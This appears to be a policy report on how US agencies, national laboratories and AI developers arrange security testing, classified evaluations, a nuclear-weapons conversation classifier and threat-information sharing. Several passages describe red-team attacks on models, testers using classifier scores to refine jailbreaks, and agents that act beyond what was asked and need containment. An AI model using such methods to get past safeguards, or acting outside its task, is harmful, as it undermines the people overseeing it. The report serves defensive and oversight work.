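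Ownership is hardest to settle when the laboratory trains a model further on its own data. The Genesis drafts offer three options: the side that did the training owns the new weights, both sides own them, or the laboratory owns the training code and the partner owns the weights. None of these would work well for a commercial model that a laboratory had trained on weapons data. The new weights would contain the company's trade secrets and the government's classified information, so neither side could safely give them to anyone else, whoever owned them. For such a model, the agreement should focus on who keeps the copy and who eventually destroys it.

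Under the drafts, a side that wants to publish must consider the other's objections but need not accept them, except where confidential or controlled information is at stake. This is a reasonable balance, because a full veto would let a developer suppress an unfavourable result, and without any review, a university might publish a working attack before the developer had fixed the problem. The drafts also require safety testing before anyone releases a model that could help with tasks such as designing a pathogen.

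The clearance clause needs the most work. The Genesis funding agreement rules out access to classified information, but a team that produces some by accident must send it by registered mail to the department's classification office and restrict access to it for up to 30 days, or 90 days if it concerns nuclear material or energy. If the department doesn't reply in time, the restriction lapses. This might work for a rare accident in a chemistry project, but it would be far too slow and too lax for a project that expects to find dangerous answers. Clearances also take time, and a company can't sponsor its own, so the agency should start on them before it signs.

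"Promptly" is too vague a deadline for reporting a breach. Defence contractors have to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, which would be a sensible upper limit. The exit clause matters because a partner can leave while still holding something valuable. The Genesis data use agreement bars each side from continuing to use models that the other brought to the project, unless it gets a separate licence. It also ends a partner's rights immediately if the department decides that the partner's financial trouble creates an unmanageable risk of a transfer to a country such as China. A security agreement should protect the developer with a similar clause, because the developer's model weights could be at risk if a laboratory changed contractors or a university lost its secure facility.

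Extra clauses cost money. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, a note by the law firm Carlton Fields, warned companies that even the ordinary Genesis terms may bring expensive data and cybersecurity obligations. A large developer can absorb the cost, but a small company or a university with few compliance staff may decide not to take part.

### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

A developer can place its model inside a government facility. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to install a model on the Venado supercomputer, in an arrangement that also included Microsoft. The three weapons laboratories share Venado, and Los Alamos planned from the start to move it to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). By August, it was on that network and running OpenAI's o3 model. According to a later announcement, its intended uses included studying how plutonium ages and checking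 safeguards against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

This arrangement lets scientists ask secret questions without sending them to a company. But it puts a copy of OpenAI's weights on a computer that OpenAI does not run. The classified network should protect that copy well against hackers on the internet, but less well against insiders. It probably also slows updates, because someone has to bring each new version into a closed system.

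OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes two planned safeguards for nuclear security work: a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. The cleared researchers are valuable because the laboratory can discuss classified findings with them. The review is harder to judge because the announcement doesn't specify who decides if OpenAI objects to a use that the laboratory wants. The contract should specify this, because such disagreements can become serious, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over limits on military use shows.

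The announcements also give no price, breach deadline or exit terms. The Venado deal is therefore a better guide to the technical set-up than to the contract. Genesis has much more public material on contracts.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order told the Energy Secretary to build a shared computing platform for science and to set rules for outside partners, including standard agreements, policies on intellectual property, "uniform and stringent" controls on access to data, and vetting of users. The Mission has put developers, laboratories and universities under common terms on a scale that no security programme has publicly matched, although its own projects concern subjects such as fusion and chip design rather than AI security.

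The Department of Energy began with the weakest instrument, the memorandum of understanding, which it signed with 24 organisations in December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), they had either expressed interest or already had relevant projects with the department. The wording was negotiable, and FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* reported that one start-up, Radical AI, went back and forth with the department to fit the memorandum to its own expertise.

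In February 2026 the Department of Energy added a consortium to match partners and run working groups. The non-profit RTI International manages it through a partnership intermediary agreement, under which an outside body brokers collaborations for the government. The department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists working groups on models, data, computing and robotics. None is specifically about security, which seems an oversight because the consortium brings together so many potential targets.

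The research awards came with binding agreements. The Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits 4 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). Further awards in October brought the total to 297. These included $159 million for 12 larger projects (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*). Teams typically own their inventions, and the government gets rights to use them (MeriTalk, *Energy GENESIS*).

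The draft contracts give the department strong powers over who takes part. Foreign organisations need a waiver, the work must take place in the United States, and each team must send an updated staff list every year. If the department reviews a team and sees a risk of foreign influence, it can remove a person or restrict access to data, and the team can't appeal against the result. These powers are probably necessary for a security programme, but they give officials a lot of discretion over individual researchers. A university should therefore ask how it will learn the reasons for a removal.

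Companies have contributed mostly in kind. In October, 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The main funding competition was worth $293 million. The real gap is smaller, because companies can value credits at prices they set themselves. Federal agencies have also committed more than $5 billion to the wider effort, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

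Future public funding is less certain. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for work related to Genesis. As of early December, the department was operating on temporary funding that expires on 11 December 2026. An agency planning a similar programme should make sure its security measures don't depend on next year's budget, because the laboratory will still have to protect a developer's model if the research money stops.

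### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

Britain has a dedicated body for this kind of work, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million in initial public funding. It brings together the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Their research partners include the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research. The innovation company Plexal helps involve industry.

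The main attraction of this design is that intelligence officers and academics work on a shared research programme. An American university would more often have a grant from one agency, and might never meet the people who know how foreign attackers operate. Security is also the British laboratory's main purpose, whereas in Genesis it is a requirement placed on work done for other purposes.

However, its initial budget was slightly smaller than the average of the 12 larger Genesis awards, and Britain has fewer leading developers to protect. The arrangement might also be harder to copy in the United States, where relevant expertise is spread across many institutions under different sponsors. A modest American version could still work, with the NSA's AI security centre using section 6601 to bring in two or three universities and a national laboratory and giving them a shared list of problems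 to solve.

### Whether laboratories can check their own suppliers

One could object that these partnerships make the laboratories customers, and perhaps promoters, of the companies they help to check. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page lists adversarial testing and model assessment among the department's tasks, alongside its partnerships with industry. Los Alamos, for example, helped OpenAI assess whether the company's models could assist in making biological weapons, and it now uses OpenAI's models for its own research.

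The laboratory's August 2025 announcement reads like marketing in places. It quotes praise from an OpenAI executive and an Nvidia vice president calling Venado "a time machine for science". The deal also had political value for OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025), the company presented it as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration.

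Genesis adds a financial reason for concern. Its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that partnerships are important because funding limits what the programme can do. A laboratory that relies on free computing credits has a motive to stay on good terms with the company that provides them. Universities have a similar motive because, as Wilkinson notes, large teams had to include a company to apply for Genesis money.

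The laboratories reply that they need the best available tools. When the Venado deal began, Los Alamos director Thom Mason argued that more complex threats to the country required new technology. The laboratory also says its earlier projects with OpenAI improved AI safety. OpenAI expected the work on biological weapons to lead to joint safety work on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. People who use a model every day may also notice faults that a short test would miss. And the Department of Energy has agreements with several rival developers, so its laboratories need not depend on any one of them.

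These are good reasons to have the partnerships, but they don't answer the objection. A laboratory with several suppliers can more easily criticise one of them, but if its plans depend on AI, it may still be reluctant to report bad news about the technology in general. No laboratory is publicly known to have softened an assessment to please a developer, but many assessments are secret, so outsiders would struggle to detect such a case.

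An agency can use the agreement to reduce the risk. It can pay for the assessment itself and require the laboratory to use a team that has no part in buying or promoting the developer's products. It can also require the laboratory to disclose any credits or discounts it gets from the developer. The Genesis bridge agreement already requires written approval before one party uses another's name in a press release, and a security agreement could ban joint publicity until the assessment is over. The conflict-of-interest clause in the Genesis funding agreement covers the team that receives the award, while the laboratory's duties come from its operating contract with the department. The agency should read that contract too before it relies on the laboratory's judgement.

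## Testing models with laboratory specialists

Testing can start once the developer, the agency and the laboratory have signed their agreement. The laboratory's specialists question the model and grade its answers, then send the developer only what it may lawfully read. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in May 2026 that companies can't carry out national security evaluations on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

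### How a test works

The partners first have to agree on a specific question, because "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. The question should specify an attacker, a task and a comparison, such as whether the model helps a chemistry graduate with a weapons-related task more than a search engine would. Testers call this extra help "uplift". When CAISI announced new testing agreements in May, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that it should publish what it was testing for, because "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". Publishing every detail could help an attacker, but the developer needs to know which dangers a good result rules out.

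The partners must also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on. Testing with them off shows what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards, while testing with them on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model. A good result with safeguards on is little evidence of how the model would perform without them.

The next step is to give the testers access to the model. The agreement should already specify whether they use the developer's servers or a copy on a government computer, but they may also need to see more than the model's replies. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that Anthropic gave government testers the scores that its classifiers assigned to their messages. A classifier is a separate AI system that sorts content into categories, here harmful and harmless. The scores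 let the testers refine their attacks much faster than an outsider could. Such a test is good at finding weak points, but it probably overstates how easily a real attacker would find them.

The specialists then write the test on a classified computer system. They need questions and a marking guide describing what a correct answer contains, so that two experts would give an answer the same score. The questions may be secret as well as the answers, because a well-chosen question can reveal which part of a weapons project is hard.

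In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, an unclassified test it developed with CAISI to measure how much models help with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated 600 questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use.

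Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without the underlying ability. Classified tests have the same protection as long as the questions stay on government systems.

Testers should ask each question several times, because a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, testers need to record every step as well as check the final result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent can appear to have booked a flight correctly and still have made a huge mistake along the way.

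An agent may also do something that nobody asked for. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is voluntary, recommends that organisations monitor for such activity, check that the monitoring works, and verify their containment before they restart an agent. It also covers notifying the government. A laboratory that tests hacking ability should take this advice seriously because it deliberately gives a capable model tools and a target. It should keep the target on an isolated network and decide beforehand who can stop the test.

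Finally, the laboratory has to report its findings to the developer. A bare verdict, such as "the model gives too much help", may be safe to release, but engineers need more detail to know what to fix. The full record has that detail but may be classified. A useful compromise is to describe the warning signs in terms that the government can release to the developer. The developer's cleared employees can hear more, but they can't pass it on to uncleared colleagues.

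### The filter for nuclear weapons questions

The best-documented case of such a compromise is a filter that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories. The partnership began in April 2024, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made its tests public that November. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment to see what the models would reveal.

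The NNSA then used what it had learned to write a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level low enough to share with Anthropic. The company turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, so Anthropic never needed the weapons secrets.

The NNSA could not share classified material, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

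Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly.

These are good results, but the test was too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. The three percentages are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If the set had slightly more than 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 9 per cent chance of flagging none of those 80. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 0.1 per cent, the partners would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. The score may also overstate the classifier's accuracy if Anthropic measured it on prompts that it had already used to refine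 the classifier.

Anthropic has since used the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but the red team was deliberately writing worrying prompts, and a real weapons-builder would probably be more careful.

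The company said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. They could copy the method with fairly little work, since much of the effort went into the list of warning signs.

The partnership's current status is less clear. President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) identified the classifier as one of the projects at stake. Anthropic can run the classifier without the NNSA's help, but it would need the agency to update the list or check a new version against classified knowledge. An agency that starts a similar project should agree with its partner in advance on who will maintain the classifier if the partnership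 breaks down.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is very rare. In a hypothetical example, people have 10 million conversations with a model, and 100 of them are of real concern. A filter catches 95 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

The filter then flags 95 of the 100 worrying conversations. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. Fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 10,100 flagged conversations are therefore worrying.

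| Illustrative case | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter described above | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| It catches every real case | 100 | About 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Its false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 95 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| A second check keeps 95% of real cases and removes 99% of false alarms | About 90 | About 100 | 47% |

Cutting false alarms raises the share of flagged cases that are real far more than catching every real case does. A programme should therefore ask first about a filter's false-alarm rate, although developers tend to advertise detection rates or overall accuracy.

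The number of flags also determines how many reviewers the developer needs. If a person takes ten minutes to review each flag, 10,100 flags take nearly 1,700 hours. That is a week's work for about 42 full-time reviewers, so the developer would need that many if the 10 million conversations represent a week of traffic. With the second check, about 190 flags remain, which one full-time reviewer could handle in a week. Anthropic's summaries are a check of this kind, though the figures in the last row are assumptions, not measurements of its system. A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

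Some of the reviewers need to know about nuclear weapons, and few people do. It would make sense for the developer's staff to remove the obvious mistakes and leave the few remaining cases for laboratory specialists to advise on. The agreement should include money to pay for the specialists' time, because otherwise the laboratory may have nobody available once its tests are finished.

A developer should report to the government only cases that a person has reviewed, with the reason for concern. In the example, more than 99 per cent of raw flags would concern people who had done nothing wrong, such as students and journalists, and investigators who received them all would soon learn to ignore the reports. Officials shouldn't treat the number of flags as a measure of the threat, since a nuclear crisis in the news can raise it even if no more people are trying to build a weapon.

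### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI's agreements with five developers are broader than the partnership that produced the nuclear filter, in which one agency worked with one company on a single danger. The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. By the time CAISI added the other three in May 2026, it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the Trump administration's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

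The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release. They also allow testing in classified environments, so government specialists can use secret questions without a separate contract for each model.

CAISI brings in specialists through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. People from across government can take part in the evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST's announcement does not list the laboratories involved, so an agency that wants help from a particular laboratory should ask CAISI whether that laboratory already takes part. If it does, its specialists may be able to join an existing test, which would be much quicker than negotiating new access to a model.

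CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. This total shows that developers are willing to share their models, but it is a poor measure of how much testing took place, because an evaluation could be a short set of automated questions or months of work by weapons scientists. NIST does not say how many were of each kind or how often a developer changed a model as a result.

Outsiders can learn more from CAISI's published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found significant security weaknesses. But CAISI appears to have stopped publishing such findings. In a June letter, Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop, and asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models. These are good reasons to publish results about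 a public model, but weaker reasons to publish a method for getting weapons advice out of one.

CAISI also has little money for this work. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A body this small can't employ its own experts on every kind of weapon, so it depends heavily on specialists whom other agencies pay. As of November 2026, it had no permanent director, and its new official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

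### The Mjölnir testbed for energy firms

Laboratories can also test models for the organisations that use them. Lawrence Livermore and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office built the Mjölnir AI Testbed for the energy sector. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* lists possible users of the testbed, including utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors, national laboratories and research organisations.

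A user uploads a model and runs simulated attacks on it. The testbed measures how easily an attacker could manipulate the model or make it leak information. It applies the same measures to other models so the user can compare them. An electricity company choosing between two models could see which one resists attack better, and by how much.

A model that knows no weapons secrets could still be a bad choice for a control room, because a misleading input might make it recommend the wrong action. The testbed seems best suited to models the user has a copy of. A utility that rents a commercial model over the internet normally has no copy to upload, so it would need the developer's help.

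Mjölnir needs less negotiation than the classified tests, because the user brings the model and receives the results. It could be a good starting point for a laboratory that has AI security expertise but no agreement with a major developer. However, a good score on a general test doesn't show that a model is safe in a particular plant, where the model will have plant-specific data and connections to other equipment.

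### Classified benchmarks and covered frontier models

Executive Order 14409 added a classified benchmark of hacking ability that determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, but must first consult officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The NSA also helps to set the standard it judges models against.

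The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. The order therefore doesn't replace CAISI's agreements or the NNSA's tests.

The White House order envisages that the developer of a covered model will give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose them together. Access is subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders.

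The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will qualify, because the criteria are secret. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests adding a public screening test. Export rules have long combined published limits for encryption strength and computer performance with secret government assessment methods. Hacking ability is harder than encryption strength to reduce to one number, but even a rough public screen would show most developers that they needn't worry about qualifying.

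Critics also question whether the process is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that a company that refuses to hand over its model can still be given the label. Breaking Defense (2026) found no way to opt out of the NSA's assessments and noted that developers might not be told the results. This criticism holds for a model already on sale, since the NSA can test it as any customer could. It is less convincing for an unreleased model, which the NSA can hardly test properly without access from the developer.

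The administration finalised the framework in early August 2026. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer may still share a model with a foreign government. The question about foreign governments matters for any developer that also lets Britain's AI Security Institute test its models.

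The White House told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion may do little harm while these models are worse at hacking than the best closed ones. Over time, though, it looks like a serious gap, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad result but can't recall downloaded weights.

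Semafor's commentary argues that a secret process does not inspire confidence, since nobody approves medicines or cars that way. It also says that much of the value of the process may lie in giving the government an early look at new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. This second argument justifies keeping the test questions and results secret, but it is a weak reason to hide the timetable, the confidentiality terms or the way to challenge a decision, because none of these would help an attacker.

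### Which models the government has reviewed

There appears to be no public list of models that have gone through the final framework. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, and he did not confirm that the programme was fully running. The models whose release the government is known to have restricted all came earlier, while officials were still designing the framework.

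The first models were Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days. DiMolfetta reports that even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. Leicht's *Locked Down* says that before officials accepted Fable's return, Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate the classifiers that make it refuse dangerous requests, including the classifiers' limits. If so, the discussion was as much about the safeguards as about the model's abilities.

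At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of trusted partners, and it told officials who they were. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

That think tank argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made a similar argument on the day of OpenAI's limited release. A White House official denied it, saying that co-operation is voluntary and companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, according to *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Reporter.gr's Greek account of a CNBC story.

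The official is right about the order, which says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licences. But the government used a different legal power to impose compulsory export controls on Anthropic, so a developer that refuses a voluntary review now has to consider that the government may use such a power instead. This matters to laboratories because a good test depends on engineers volunteering information about where their model is weak, and a developer that feels it has no choice may share as little as possible.

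### Whether 30 days is enough

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The main argument for a shorter period is competition, since a month is a long time for a developer whose rivals release new models every few weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned in July that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead, as the Chinese company Moonshot released a model close to the best American ones. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes the fear behind the review that attackers will get these abilities before defenders have repaired their systems. A longer review would also delay the defenders' access, because the trusted partners have to wait for it to end.

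Testers can also keep working after the 30 days, which come before the release to trusted partners. They can continue between that release and the public release, which may be weeks later, and CAISI's agreements let it keep testing after the public release as well.

Anthropic's experience with government testers suggests that 30 days may be too short. The company found single evaluations useful, but outside teams uncovered more complex weaknesses when they worked with it over a long period and came to know its systems well. In the nuclear project, which took even longer, the partners tested for a year before they began to build the filter. Thirty days is also the maximum, and that time may have to cover installing the model on a classified system, running the tests, and getting approval to release the findings. If the testers find a serious problem on day 25 and the developer needs the remaining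 five days to fix it, the testers have no time to check the repair.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on how much the testers have prepared. It should be enough to run an existing test on a new version of a familiar model, but it is too short to write a new classified test, get security clearances for new staff or study an unfamiliar kind of danger. The reviews of June and July don't show whether 30 days is enough. Both ended within that time, but the public accounts describe negotiations and include little about what testing took place.

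A laboratory can make the most of the 30-day test period by keeping its questions, marking guides and cleared staff ready between releases. It can also ask for early versions of a model during training, since the order lets developers consult the government about models under development. The testers could then find most of the problems in an early version and use the 30 days to check the finished one. The agreement should specify what happens if they need more time, because the order contains no procedure for an extension.

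## Sharing threat information with AI developers

Testing a model can show what an attacker could do with it, but not who is trying to steal it or how. Intelligence agencies learn some of this by spying abroad, and developers can find some of it in their own logs. Each has only part of this information, so each needs threat information from the other, meaning facts a defender can act on about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave.

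### How a warning reaches a developer

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign group has rented servers to break into a developer's network. The developer needs the servers' addresses, and perhaps a description of how the group usually gets in, but not the message itself. Analysts therefore write a version without the details that would reveal how the NSA got the information. Intelligence reports often have a "tear line" for this purpose, with the secret text above it and the releasable text below.

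Removing signs of the source from threat information can be difficult. If only four people knew about a group's servers, the group could infer from the addresses alone that someone is reading its messages. Officials have to choose between warning the developer and protecting the source, and they may wait until the same addresses turn up in a less sensitive source. Laboratories have a similar problem with weapons knowledge, which is why the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs instead of the secrets behind it.

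The sender next marks how far the warning may travel. Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which an international association of incident response teams maintains:

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who got it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
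| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

These markings are separate from secrecy classifications, and no statute enforces them. A company that ignores one mainly risks getting fewer warnings in future, unless its agreement with the sender makes the markings binding. Many developers run their models on a cloud provider's computers. Because the provider is a supplier, not a client, a developer would need the sender's permission to pass on a TLP:AMBER warning, even though the provider is the company that could block the attack.

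How the government shares threat information with a developer depends on which employees have clearances. Cleared employees can hear the full information in an approved room, but they can't copy it into the company's security software. Uncleared engineers can use the releasable version immediately, though they may not understand why it is urgent. Sharing both versions often makes sense, because a cleared manager can then tell the engineers to put other work aside without explaining why.

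The engineers then block the addresses and search old logs for earlier visits. Ideally, they also tell the agency what they found. Even a report that they found nothing is useful, because it suggests that the group hasn't started or is using other servers. If they find a new address, the agency can warn other companies. Developers can easily neglect to report back, since they already have what they need and may not want to admit to a breach. An agreement should name the person who will report back and set a deadline.

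Warnings also start with developers. The steps are much the same, except that the company removes its customers' personal data instead of intelligence sources.

### The main channels

The NSA set up its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center mainly for defence contractors. Its analysts can describe how foreign attackers work, and the companies can report what they see on their own networks. AI developers would benefit from access to people who read foreign intelligence, but any developer without military contracts would need a separate arrangement. Laboratories and universities can join the AI security centre housed there as partners.

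CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as guidance for companies that provide, develop or adopt AI and want to share information voluntarily. They share it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group in which CISA works with companies and other agencies. In the playbook, CISA asks companies for details of an incident, such as what happened, how they noticed it and which AI systems it affected. Laboratories and universities that run AI systems can use the playbook too.

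CISA has made no known announcement that it has withdrawn or replaced the playbook. But the playbook dates from the last week of the Biden administration, and CISA has since reorganised some of its dealings with industry. In July 2026 it created a set of councils for critical infrastructure called ANCHOR-CI, which *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes as an advisory framework with an initial life of two years. Councils like these are good for discussing trends but probably too slow for urgent warnings. A company that plans to use the playbook should first check that the contacts in it still work.

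The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised a third channel, an AI information sharing and analysis centre. Many industries already have such a centre, where members share warnings. The plan gave the job to Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, called the centre's status an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be ready. No public launch was known by early December.

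One reason for the delay may be reluctance to duplicate what companies already do. CyberScoop reported that Andersen hoped to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's efforts. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) likewise urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. Meserole runs one of those channels, the Frontier Model Forum, so his preference is unsurprising. His advice is still reasonable for large developers, which already have several places to take a warning. It helps small developers and universities less, and they would gain most from a centre with open membership.

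The largest AI developers support the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of this information, all limited to safety and security. For example, a member may use a rival's warning to improve its own safeguards or tests, but not to make a better product. This limit matters because a description of a weakness can also reveal how a model works.

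The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members share. Laboratories and universities are not part of the sharing agreement. The Forum planned to try sharing with other developers first, and in May it was still exploring how to share with governments.

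| Channel | Members | Content | Likely speed | Legal cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA collaboration centre | NSA analysts, defence contractors and other partners | Foreign attackers' methods and traces | Fast if the information is already releasable | Partial, as explained below |
| CISA's playbook | CISA, companies and other agencies | Incidents and weaknesses in AI systems | Depends on when the company reports | The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, if the information qualifies |
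| AI sharing centre | Undecided | AI threats across many industries | Not operating | Undecided |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Potentially the fastest, with no declassification | The members' agreement, plus the Act if the information qualifies |

The speeds in the table are judgements, because none of these channels publishes how long its warnings take. A programme would probably need at least two of the channels. The Forum can tell its members that an attack is under way, but it has no intelligence agents to find out who is behind the attack.

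### What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects

Companies can share warnings without a special law, but their lawyers worry that a customer could sue over the disclosure of account data, or that a competition authority could object to rivals exchanging information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk for two kinds of information.

The Act defines a "cyber threat indicator" as information needed to describe or identify a threat. Examples include a method of defeating a security control, a software vulnerability, signs that an attacker is scouting a network, and the harm an incident has caused. The Act also covers "defensive measures", such as a rule that blocks a malicious address.

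Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises the protections for companies that share cyber threat information. They are exempt from antitrust liability for sharing it with each other, and protected from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems and sharing what they find. Nobody can get the information through a freedom of information request, and sharing it doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. Federal agencies may use it mainly for cybersecurity, with a few exceptions such as preventing a death. Companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

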